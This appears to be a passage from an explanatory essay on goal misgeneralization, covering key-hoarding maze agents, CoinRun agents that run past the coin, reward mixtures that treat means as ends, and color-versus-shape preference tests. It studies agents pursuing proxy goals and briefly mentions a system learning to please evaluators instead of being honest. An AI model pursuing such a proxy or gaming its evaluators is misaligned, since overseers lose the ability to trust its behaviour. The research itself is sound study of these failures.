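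In the maze without a door, about 97 percent of the model's moves were optimal, and 75 percent of the others went toward the key. The 75 percent figure therefore covers only a small number of mistakes, and Arghal and colleagues don't report how often a random mistake would have brought the model closer to the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the key lay on one of them. The model picked it up in 67 percent of runs, but this isn't over-collection, because it required no detour.

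The researchers did not train the language model on mazes with too few keys. It may have learned from ordinary text that keys tend to be useful, and the prompt explained what the key symbol meant. A preference for keys in a test is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that scarcity in training caused it. The evidence from the reinforcement learning agents is stronger because researchers varied the agents' training. The over-collection largely went away when Abdel Sadek and colleagues made about a tenth of the training levels key-rich, and when Shah and colleagues lengthened the training episodes from 25 steps to 100.

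## Why training can make every key look worth collecting

The agents in the keys-and-chests experiments collected keys that could never earn them any reward. In their training mazes, however, collecting every key was the right strategy, as some simple arithmetic shows.

An agent that has collected m keys in a level with C chests can earn a reward of at most min(m, C) from them, because opening a chest gives a reward of 1 and uses up a key. The table applies this limit to the two kinds of level in the 2025 game, which have either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests.

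| Keys collected (m) | If every key were worth one chest | Reward available in a key-poor level (C = 10) | Reward available in a key-rich level (C = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | The level has no fourth key | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | The level has no tenth key | 3 |

When a level has fewer keys than chests, min(m, C) equals m, so every key is worth one chest. An agent trained only on such levels never encounters an exception. In the key-rich level, three keys are worth a chest each and the other seven are worth nothing.

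Keys don't become surplus during play either, because each chest the agent opens removes one key and one chest from the level. A key-poor level that starts with 3 keys and 10 chests goes to 2 and 9, then 1 and 8, so keys stay scarce until the end. A key-rich level that starts with 10 keys and 3 chests goes to 9 and 2, then 8 and 1, with seven keys too many at every stage.

There are small exceptions. The walls in the 2025 game are random, so in rare cases they could cut off enough chests to leave a spare key in a key-poor level. A key that the agent picks up just before the 128-step limit is also useless, but the agent's observation includes no clock, so it can't learn to skip late keys.

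Other rules lead to the same behavior in training. An agent could learn to stop after three keys, since it never sees a fourth. It would then do well in key-rich levels, but only because they happen to have three chests. Or it could learn to compare its keys with the remaining chests, as the designers want.

### How a chest's reward reaches the key

The agent receives its reward at the chest, perhaps many steps after it took the key. For the key to matter, training has to connect the two events. In the 2022 agents, as Langosco and colleagues explain, the actor learns to optimize the value estimates that the critic provides. After each move, training compares the critic's estimates before and after it:

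δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the critic's estimate before the move, r is the reward for the move, and V(s′) is the critic's estimate afterward. If δ is positive, the move turned out better than estimated, so training raises V(s) and makes the actor more likely to repeat the move.

Early in training, the critic's estimates are close to zero everywhere. Suppose the agent happens to pick up a key and walks onto a chest eight steps later. Only the last step has a large δ, so the critic's estimate rises for being on the square next to the chest with a key. The next time the agent steps onto that square with a key, that step also has a positive δ, although it earns no reward, and the estimate for the square before it rises. Over many episodes, the higher estimates spread back along the route to the moment when the agent takes the key.

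Suppose the critic's estimate is by then 0.9 for an agent that has just taken a key, and 0.3 for an agent that stands beside one and often wanders off. For the step onto the key, δ is 0 + 0.999 × 0.9 − 0.3, or about 0.6. The agent gets no reward for this step, but training strongly encourages it to take the key again.

Some of the credit also reaches the key more directly, because the algorithm adds up the δ values of later moves, giving each one less weight the later it comes. In both the 2022 and 2025 experiments, the weight shrinks by about 5 percent per step. A chest eight steps after the key contributes about 66 percent of its δ to the step onto the key, while a chest a hundred steps later contributes about 0.5 percent. When the chest is far away, nearly all the credit for the key has to come through the critic's estimates.

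In the training levels, the agent is right to take the key, and the credit for taking it is correct. In the key-rich levels, an accurate critic would assign no gain to an eighth key. But if training never included an eighth key, nothing has corrected the critic's estimate for it or the actor's tendency to fetch it. The researchers also stop updating the network before the test, so the agent can't learn from the wasted trips it makes there.

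### Why keys may be easier to learn than chests

The min(m, C) example shows that the agent could learn to fetch every key without losing reward. It doesn't show why an agent would learn this rather than learning to compare the number of keys and chests. Langosco and colleagues consider two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, and a proxy goal must exist. They add that these conditions are not sufficient, because an agent could still learn the intended objective when both hold.

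In their view, training favors some proxies because they are easier to learn. They suggest that key collecting may be one of these because it is less *sparse* than chest opening, meaning that it happens more often. The agent can't open a chest without first taking a key, so it always takes at least as many keys as it opens chests. The difference is greatest early in training. If an untrained agent finds a key in 40 of 100 episodes and then reaches a chest in half of those, it takes a key twice as often as it opens a chest.

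This explanation is incomplete because taking a key earns no reward. More frequent pickups help the agent learn only after the critic has learned from chests to assign value to keys. From then on, every pickup produces its own δ, so the agent gets feedback on its search for keys without waiting for a chest. Langosco and colleagues offered the idea only as one possible reason and did not test it. One test would be to place every training key next to a chest, so the agent could open the chest one step after taking the key. If frequent feedback from keys causes hoarding, agents trained this way should hoard less.

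Langosco and colleagues also expect agents to prefer proxies that depend on simpler features. An agent that fetches every key only has to find the keys in the picture. An agent that stops when it has enough must also compare the number of keys it holds with the number of chests left. In levels with fewer keys than chests, this comparison always has the same result, so an agent that learns it gets no more reward than one that doesn't.

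### How little a detour costs

At the 2022 discount factor of 0.999, a 30-step delay reduces a reward's value by only about 3 percent, unless the episode ends first. So even in key-poor levels, where the agent needs every key, fetching them in a worse order may reduce the return only slightly. Suppose an agent with one key is standing in a corridor, with a chest two steps to its left, a key fifteen steps to its right, and another chest three steps beyond that key. If it opens the near chest first, it opens the two chests after 2 and 22 steps, for a return of about 1.98. If it gets the key first, it opens them after 18 and 38 steps, for a return of about 1.94.

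The habit of fetching keys first lowers this agent's return by only 1.6 percent. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would lower the return by about 15 percent. The layout of a random maze can easily change the return by more than 1.6 percent, so training gives the agent only a weak signal for learning the better order.

A detour can lose the agent much more reward when it pushes a chest past the time limit. In a 128-step episode, a 30-step detour that delays a chest from step 90 to step 120 loses 3 percent of the chest's value, while one that delays it from step 100 to step 130 loses all of it. Training therefore does very little to correct an agent that hoards keys but still opens every chest in time, even in key-rich levels. Most of the pressure to stop hoarding has to come from episodes in which the agent runs out of time.

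### What the theorem on ordinary training proves

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can end with an agent that follows the proxy. The theorem assumes that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy perfectly in every level. After the shift to a distribution with more distinguishing levels, this policy's true return falls short of the best possible by more than the share of distinguishing levels there multiplied by the minimum loss that defines such a level.

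The proof constructs a policy that does what is best for the proxy in every level. In non-distinguishing levels, this is also best for the true goal, so the policy loses nothing. In distinguishing levels, the policy's choice is bad for the true goal. It can lose at most 1 in any level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the margin.

Suppose one training level in a thousand is key-rich and ε is 0.01. A hoarding agent might lose 0.4 in each key-rich level and nothing elsewhere. Its average loss in training is 0.001 × 0.4, or 0.0004, well below ε. If all the levels after training are key-rich, its average loss is 0.4, a thousand times as much.

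The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient but not necessary. With 2 percent key-rich levels, the same agent would lose 0.008 on average, still within the margin. With 5 percent it would lose 0.02, so training that reached its margin could not produce this agent. However, an agent that hoarded less and lost only 0.1 per key-rich level would still be within the margin.

If training contains no distinguishing levels, the proxy is possible even with a margin of zero, and longer or more exact training on the same levels would not rule it out. The keys game fits this case only approximately, because an agent following the proxy can lose a little reward in key-poor levels too, as in the corridor. Those losses must also fit within the margin.

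In practice, the margin is never zero, because training is finite and the researchers in both experiments gave the actor a small bonus for varying its choice of actions. This bonus pulls the actor slightly away from the best policy. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for much longer in another of their games, the agents became slightly more resistant to goal misgeneralization, as one would expect if the margin shrank.

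The theorem shows only what is possible. A policy that pursues chests correctly in every level is also within the margin, and the proof gives no reason to expect the hoarding policy instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they did not model inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others. A similar lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper about training AI systems to answer honestly, shows that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals *may* lead to goal misgeneralization. For example, a system could learn to predict how people will evaluate its answers instead of to be honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct.

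The experiments also suggest that factors other than the share of distinguishing levels affect whether an agent learns the wrong goal. In the game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for the longer training runs, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, which lies on a dish in non-distinguishing levels. The researchers marked the dish in six layers of the observation and the cheese in only one, to encourage the agent to pursue the dish. Even so, about 1 percent of distinguishing levels was enough to prevent the failure, compared with about 10 percent in the keys game. The keys game may have a larger margin of error because it is harder, or hoarding may lose less reward per level than going to an empty dish. The key proxy may also be easier to learn. The theorem can't show which of these explanations is correct. Brown and Young address this gap by trying to use an agent's training history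 to predict which goal it will learn.

### Treating means as ends

A key-hoarding agent seems to treat a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* how much harm this confusion can do when it is part of the reward function. They distinguish terminal goals, which are worth reaching for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are worth reaching only for what they lead to.

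The model has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where its reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability p of reaching the instrumental goal, where its reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common state. The agent's score is its long-run average reward per step, without discounting.

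With p at 0.01 and M at 20, an agent that always moves on needs about 102 steps for a full round and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, which is 1, a full round earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the mistaken reward therefore stays there forever. Its true score is −1 per step, the worst possible in this model.

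Marklund and colleagues define the mistake as a mixture of reward and value:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The value of a state is the reward that an ideal agent can still expect from there, relative to its long-run average. The mistaken reward may differ from this mixture in scale or by a constant, but neither difference changes which policy is best. For any fixed β above zero, however small, the agent provably ends up with a score of −1 if M is large enough and p small enough. For a β of 0.1, the proof covers every case with M above 900 and p below about 0.033.

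Such mixtures can arise when a system learns its reward function from people's choices. Someone comparing two short clips of a game may prefer the one that ends with the player holding a key, because the key can lead to reward later. A common learning method treats this preference as evidence that the key itself is rewarding. Marklund and colleagues cite an example from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. Agents trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

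According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable if it has both high-reward states that the agent can't visit often and high-value states that it can visit often but that give well below the average reward. They expect the problem to occur in more complex environments with these properties, but their theorem covers only the three-state model.

### How much of this carries over to keys

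The theorem doesn't apply directly to the keys agents, because their reward function was correct. Their training algorithm also didn't make the mistake that Marklund and colleagues describe. It passes the chest's value back to the key, but the actor learns from changes in value, so an agent gets credit once for taking a key and no more for standing still with it in its inventory. In the three-state model, by contrast, the agent receives the mistaken reward again at every step. Marklund and colleagues point to work by Knox and colleagues that illustrates the difference. Rewarding each action according to how far it falls short of the best available action leaves the best policies unchanged, but using value itself as the reward may change them.

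The two properties still help us judge how bad the hoarding could become. If an agent pursues a goal that gives some credit for keys and some for chests, we can treat that goal as the mistaken reward, even though nobody trained the agent on it. The property of rare high rewards then applies well, since each chest gives its reward only once and a key-rich level has three chests.

The property of repeatable low-reward states applies only partly to keys. Taking a key gives no reward, and there are many keys, but each one disappears when taken, so the agent can collect at most ten. It can't stay with the keys forever as the Atari agents stayed on the ladder. The keys should therefore delay the agent for a limited time, after which it turns to the chests if it has time left. The inventory icons in the 2022 game are more like the ladder, because pursuing them doesn't use them up. If new keys kept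 appearing in the maze, an agent that valued them highly enough could neglect the chests entirely.

### The same count at every level of attachment

All four levels of attachment pick out the same objects in training, so m is the same under each. Whichever description one uses, the chest's value passes back to the same act and pickups are equally frequent.

An agent could learn any of the four descriptions with or without a limit. Without one, it would treat each new item as worth another chest, so its estimate would keep rising with m. With a limit, it would stop doing so once it had enough items for the remaining chests, as min(m, C) requires. All eight possibilities fit the training levels.

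A test with ten ordinary keys and three chests shows whether an agent learned the limit, because only agents that didn't learn it go out of their way for the other seven keys. The test doesn't distinguish between the four descriptions, because ten ordinary keys count as ten under each of them.

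## CoinRun: an agent that passes the coin by

The four levels of attachment are all ways of picking out an item to pursue. In CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent only for reaching the coin, but it learned to move in a particular direction instead.

### One coin per level

A CoinRun level is a long side-scrolling course of platforms, pits, saws and moving enemies. The agent starts at the far left, sees only the part of the level around it, and has to reach a coin at the far right. In Langosco and colleagues' version, the coin gives the only reward, which is 10. The episode ends when the agent touches the coin, dies or runs out of time. In the original game, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the limit is 1,000 steps, and an ideal agent needs between 50 and 500.

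No coin can be surplus in this game, but the same paper includes a variant with several coins, CoinRun-Platforms, in which the agent has to explore a larger level and sometimes retrace its steps. Each coin gives a reward of 1, and collecting all of them gives 9 more. Since every coin adds to the reward, collecting them all isn't over-collection either. The later experiments with moved coins, by Langosco and colleagues and the three groups that followed them, all use a single coin that gives a reward, and none of them tests coins that have stopped giving one.

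To be comparable to the keys game, such a test would need a visible limit on how many coins are useful, such as a purse with room for three. In the keys game, the agent can see how few chests are left. Suppose instead that an agent trains in levels with three coins and then plays levels with ten, where only the first three it touches give a reward. It would probably collect all ten, but nothing in the picture would show that seven are worthless.

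### Moving the coin

In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end of the level. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

The agent still touched many coins, because it has to cross the whole level to reach the end, and a coin at a random spot often lies in its path. In *CoinRun*, a paper named after the game, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. An agent that wanted the coin but often failed to get it could have the same success rate.

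Armstrong and colleagues' baseline was a simple script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. It got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels. The trained agent's lead of 3.6 percentage points is too large to be chance over 50,000 levels. But the agent avoids enemies and pits, so it travels farther than the script and runs into more coins by accident. The researchers think this could explain the whole gap. They also show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

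An invisible coin makes a better baseline because the agent can't see the coin but keeps its skill. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would miss a coin it couldn't see, and their agent missed the visible coin less often than that. The agent may have been weakly drawn to the coin. The difference could also come from how they counted failures, since they recorded one only if the agent missed the coin and also reached the end. If a coin in an odd place sometimes caused the agent to die or get stuck, the count would fall even if the agent was no more drawn to the coin.

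Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and compared average reward, which doesn't have this problem. Agents trained with the coin at the end earned nearly the same reward whether the moved coin was visible or invisible. This result, averaged over ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each, is the clearest evidence that the agents ignored the coin.

The repeat also rules out two simple explanations. The first is that the agent forgets a coin that has left the screen. These agents had a memory, unlike those of Langosco and colleagues, and still failed. The second is that the agent sees too few training levels. These agents had almost 100 million different levels to draw on, a thousand times as many as in the original experiment, but that didn't help because the coin was at the end of every level.

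### How much the coin has to move in training

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the training levels. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2 percent of levels, or about 2,000 of their usual 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced the failure further. One commenter on an early version of the graph read it as showing a drop to about a third at 2 percent.

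The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when more of their training levels had random coins. His untested guess was that a few such levels might be enough to teach an agent that running to the right is too simple, but not enough to make it good at anything more complicated.

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level, placing it at steps of 10 percent of the level's length. A coin in the rightmost 20 percent was therefore at the 80, 90 or 100 percent mark. Agents trained with coins at only these three positions went on to find coins anywhere in the level.

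Langosco and colleagues moved the coin rarely, but to anywhere in the level, while Shah and colleagues moved it only a short distance in about two thirds of levels. Either change made agents pursue the coin, which rules out the explanation that the original agents ignored it because coins were too hard for such networks to find.

Correcting the hoarding in the keys game took a larger number of unusual levels than correcting the CoinRun agent, perhaps because a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin and stays at the wall loses all the reward for that level.

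### What the critic and the actor learned

A trained agent could ignore the coin even though its critic values it, because only the actor chooses moves. Langosco and colleagues tested this possibility with 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without.

An accurate critic's value estimate should rise sharply when a coin appears in the middle of a level. If the end is 300 steps away and the agent is sure to get there, a coin at the end is worth 10 × 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 7.4, at the researchers' discount factor of 0.999. A coin five steps away is worth about 9.95, so seeing it nearby should raise the estimate by about a third.

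The researchers found no such increase. The critic's average estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also made attribution maps, which show how sensitive the critic's estimate is to each pixel. The wall at the end stood out at least as much as the coin. The researchers conclude from the maps only that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, not that the coin had no influence.

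So the critic had apparently learned to value being at the wall. To test whether the actor had the same goal, the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, so an actor with the same goal should have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and in all of them it went through and kept moving right.

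The actor therefore followed a different proxy from the critic. According to Langosco and colleagues, such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the correct values.

The wall test also helps choose between two common descriptions of the result, "go to the end of the level" and "move right." *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which uses CoinRun as its example of goal misgeneralization, describes the learned goal in the first way. That description fits every level with a solid wall, but "move right" fits the actor better when the wall is permeable.

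It's easy to see how an actor could learn this. Suppose a level takes 200 steps and the coin is visible only for the last 15. Moving right is nearly always a good idea for the first 185 steps, and it's still a good idea for the last 15 because the coin is also on the right. The actor gets plenty of practice at moving right and never needs a separate rule for coins. It also never practices stopping at the wall, because the coin ends the episode first. The 114 passages therefore show that the actor doesn't aim for the wall, but they don't show that it was looking for something behind the wall.

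### A network that seemed to value the coin

Before anyone moved the coin, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the inside of a CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision*. They trained the network on ordinary CoinRun until it failed only about one level in 200, then divided the critic's estimate into contributions from the features that one of the middle layers detects, such as enemies, saws and walls.

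One of these features detected coins and usually raised the critic's estimate of success. In one case, it apparently detected a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin, and the estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step. This evidence alone would suggest that the agent was pursuing coins.

The 2022 experiment also tested this published network in levels with moved coins. The network behaved like the experiment's own agent, ignoring the coin unless it happened to run into it. When the same attribution tools were applied to these levels, the coin generally no longer contributed positively. Part of this change may have a trivial cause. The network had trained on the original game, which shows the agent's speed in two squares in the corner of the picture, but the test used the Procgen version, which lacks them.

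Hilton and colleagues had themselves pointed out why attributions in CoinRun can mislead. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. The table shows what each of these would predict if the two objects appeared separately.

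| Contribution of coin and wall | Both in view, as in training | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 and −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 and +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three have the same effect in training, so training doesn't favor any of them. The results with the 950 images look most like the last row. The network that Hilton and colleagues studied might have resembled another row on ordinary levels, but it still ran past the coin.

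A real network also needn't add up separate contributions. It might detect a coin only in the right surroundings. The shape it mistook for a coin was beside a wall, which suggests this may be so. The coin's place on the screen could matter too. The agent is always at the center of the picture, and in training the coin was always ahead of it, so coins never appeared in the left half, as Hilton and colleagues note. After an agent runs past a moved coin, the coin is in that half. Even an agent that valued coins might fail to turn back, because its network had never learned how to respond to such a picture. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since agents also fail to steer toward coins that are still ahead of them.

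We can therefore learn very little about which of several goals an agent has by watching it in its training levels. CoinRun shows that looking inside the network doesn't automatically solve the problem, because attributions on training images involve the same coin and the same wall. Moving one feature of the levels while keeping the other in place distinguished the candidate goals.

Editing the network could also help. Hilton and colleagues edited theirs to stop it using its saw feature, and deaths from saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent of levels. They did the same for enemies moving left, but not for coins. If a network finished ordinary levels just as reliably without its coin feature, that would be evidence that its actor doesn't need the feature to reach the coin.

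### Whether the network registers a moved coin

If an agent's network detected that a coin was in an unusual place, the agent could ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun. When the agent's uncertainty about its next move was high, a second agent trained with moved coins chose the move instead.

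The agent got more coins with help, but it rarely asked for help when it came to the misplaced coin. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. The researchers suggest that the agent may realize there that the coin is missing. A simpler possibility is that standing at the wall was unfamiliar, because training episodes had always ended at that point. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when the agent was unsure, probably because it brought help before the agent had passed the coin.

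To find out what information the agent's network contained, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers to decide when the second agent should take over. One received the game's picture, and the other received only the activity in the next-to-last layer of the first agent's network. The helper with the picture called in the second agent in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper with the network activity called it in more often when the coin was absent (13.4 percent of steps) than when it was present (6.1 percent). It did so mostly near ledges, where coins often lay.

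Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. That may be too strong. The second helper could have settled on ledges because they were easy to use, even if the layer carried a faint trace of the coin. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to tell from the layer whether a coin is in view. The network that Hilton and colleagues studied is another reason for caution. Its actor and critic read from the same last layer, and a coin changed the critic's estimate on ordinary levels, so some information about the coin must have reached that layer.

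### Asking a person to choose between two goals

Both ways of moving the coin in training require designers to know in advance that its position matters. Armstrong and colleagues claim to have solved the CoinRun problem with a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), without giving the agent any reward information from the new levels.

After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins for 50 steps each and saved the images. ACE compared these with images from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end, and the other to getting the coin. A person could look at one typical image for each candidate and pick the correct candidate. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. In a second version, nobody chose, and the agent's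 reward was the average of the two candidates.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the script |
|---|---|---|
| Script that moves right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, after a person's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the best result as a more than fourfold improvement on the standard agent. The comparison is 16.20 points to 3.63, after subtracting the script's score from each. Without that subtraction, the agent got about 21 percent more coins than the standard agent and still missed more than a quarter of them. But it did turn back for a coin in the situation where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall, which is better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages.

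The ACE agent received no reward from the game, but the person's choice showed which reward was right, so the claim that the agent needed no new reward information is true only in a narrow sense. The agent also had extra practice in levels with moved coins. No comparison agent got the same practice with a reward only for going right, so some of the gain may have come from practice alone.

Others would have difficulty checking these points because ACE is proprietary and the paper doesn't explain how ACE arrives at its candidates. Armstrong, the lead author, and his coauthor Rebecca Gorman worked at the company Aligned AI, so they had an interest in the method's success. The result is encouraging, but someone independent needs to replicate it before anyone can call the problem solved.

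### A direction instead of an item

In CoinRun, the coin was the only source of reward, yet the actor still didn't pursue it. This result is a counterexample to the general rule, which the experiments with keys and shields could suggest, that agents learn to pursue types of items that were useful in training.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the coin's position was predictable. In the key mazes, keys are placed randomly, so the agent has to find them in the picture and can't just head in a fixed direction. In ordinary CoinRun, an agent can get the coin without looking at it. When Shah and colleagues made the coin's position slightly less predictable, their agents learned to pursue the coin.

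This explanation would also apply to mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. If they had put every key in one corner during training, their key-collecting agent might well have learned to go there too. The agent may therefore have pursued keys because of how the designers scattered them, rather than because useful items have any special appeal.

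The list of four levels is therefore incomplete, because an agent may not be pursuing an item, or even a single target. In CoinRun, the critic assigned high value to a wall while the actor moved in a particular direction, although the same reward had trained both.

Random positions make it unlikely that the key-hoarding agents relied on a fixed direction, but all four levels remain possible. The same is true of the CoinRun agents that learned to find moved coins. They must have used something about the coin itself, but it could have been its color, its shape or both. Nothing else in their game levels looked like a coin or gave a reward.

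## Tests that make agents choose between objects

To find out whether an agent recognizes its goal by color or by shape, a researcher can separate features that always went together in training. For example, the agent learns to reach a yellow line, then plays in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. If it reliably heads for the gem, color influences its choice more than shape does. Tests with surplus keys can't separate features this way because all the keys are alike.

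The method comes from child psychology. In 1988, Landau and colleagues found that infants tend to assume that a new word for an unfamiliar object refers to its shape rather than its color, size or texture. Psychologists call this the shape bias. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applied the test to image-recognition networks, and *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) applied it to agents that follow instructions.

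### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each Procgen maze, so the agent couldn't rely on a fixed direction or corner. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also in random places. The agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where it had to cross the red line to reach it.

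Neither choice is wrong under the training reward, because the agent never saw a gem or a red line in training. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines and not gems. In the keys game, by contrast, the reward itself makes surplus keys worthless.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a weakness in this test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a maze 25 squares wide, each square is then two or three pixels across, and a thin line can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible in about half and the gem in about 20 percent. The agent may often have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line.

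That probably doesn't explain the whole result. Even if the agent always reached the gem in the half of the mazes where the line was invisible, it would have had to choose the gem in 78 percent of the other mazes to reach 89 percent overall. But even in those mazes, each object was only one to four colored pixels, so the agent could see its color much better than its shape.

### A thousand agents in a smaller maze

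Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler game without these problems. Its mazes are always 5 by 5 squares, so both shapes are visible. The mazes have no dead ends, so the agent can reach either object without crossing the other. The lines and gems have matching pure colors. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The researchers trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

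The researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line against textured backgrounds. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Each agent then played the same 1,000 test mazes for each pair of objects. A trained agent normally reached an object in about 4 steps and a randomly acting agent in about 96, so the researchers could use episode length to check whether an agent was still competent.

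The researchers also measured how often agents touched objects by accident. An agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20 percent of the time, so they counted choosing an object in 80 percent of mazes as a full preference for it.

Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in 2022, though several competent agents had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred it, while others still chose the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost their competence.

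A simple preference for color over shape can't explain these results. The red line and the green line both have the right shape and the wrong color, so an agent that chose by color should have treated them alike.

### How yellow looks to a network

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store colors. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line in the red channel, the green channel or both, and it earns the same reward in each case. The table shows what appears in these two channels against a black background.

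| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent that relies on the green channel can't see the red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and seems to prefer color. If the alternative is a green line, the same agent sees exactly what it saw in training, so it may choose the line and seem to prefer shape. For an agent that relies on the red channel, the results are reversed.

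To check this, the researchers replaced the textures with black and trained 100 new agents. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels. If the explanation is right, agents that preferred the green line should also have preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They generally did, and one preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the other.

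The channel explanation doesn't account for all of the behavior. In the green channel, a green line and a yellow gem are equally bright, so an agent that chooses the line must be responding to its shape or to some related difference. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned to look for lines, with a weaker preference for green.

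The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the line. They expected no goal misgeneralization, but when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. In the red channel, the two objects differ only in shape. The researchers have no explanation for the result, but the agents that chose the gem may not have learned the line's shape, or they may have avoided the yellow line because its green component was unfamiliar.

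### Preferences that depend on the random seed

The agents in each group differed only in their seed, so chance decided which preferred the line and which the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rarer differences in 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly competent. Another did worse than a random agent when both objects were lines visible in a single channel.

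Some odd agents are bound to turn up in a search this large, so no single case means much. The split between channels matters more because it was common. It also affects how we should interpret key hoarding. Langosco and colleagues report that behavior was consistent across several seeds in each of their experiments, but agents that all hoard keys could still recognize a key by different features.

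### Twelve goals and 276 pairs

Brown and Young tested more kinds of object and trained agents on one goal after another. Their agents move through 8-by-8 mazes, get a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lose 0.1 for every other step. There are 12 possible goals, each a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue.

The researchers trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black goals. This produced 96 two-stage agents, which the main analysis combines with the 12 single-stage ones for a total of 108. The researchers trained another 190 agents with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on reward, bringing the total to 298.

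The test added the color green and two new shapes, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

They first checked whether the agents' choices were consistent. Training without distractors had never required an agent to choose between two objects, so it could have behaved erratically. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score using Elo, the system that ranks chess players:

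P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

If A's score is 200 points higher, the agent should choose A about 76 percent of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent chose more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, 89.73 percent of these predictions were correct.

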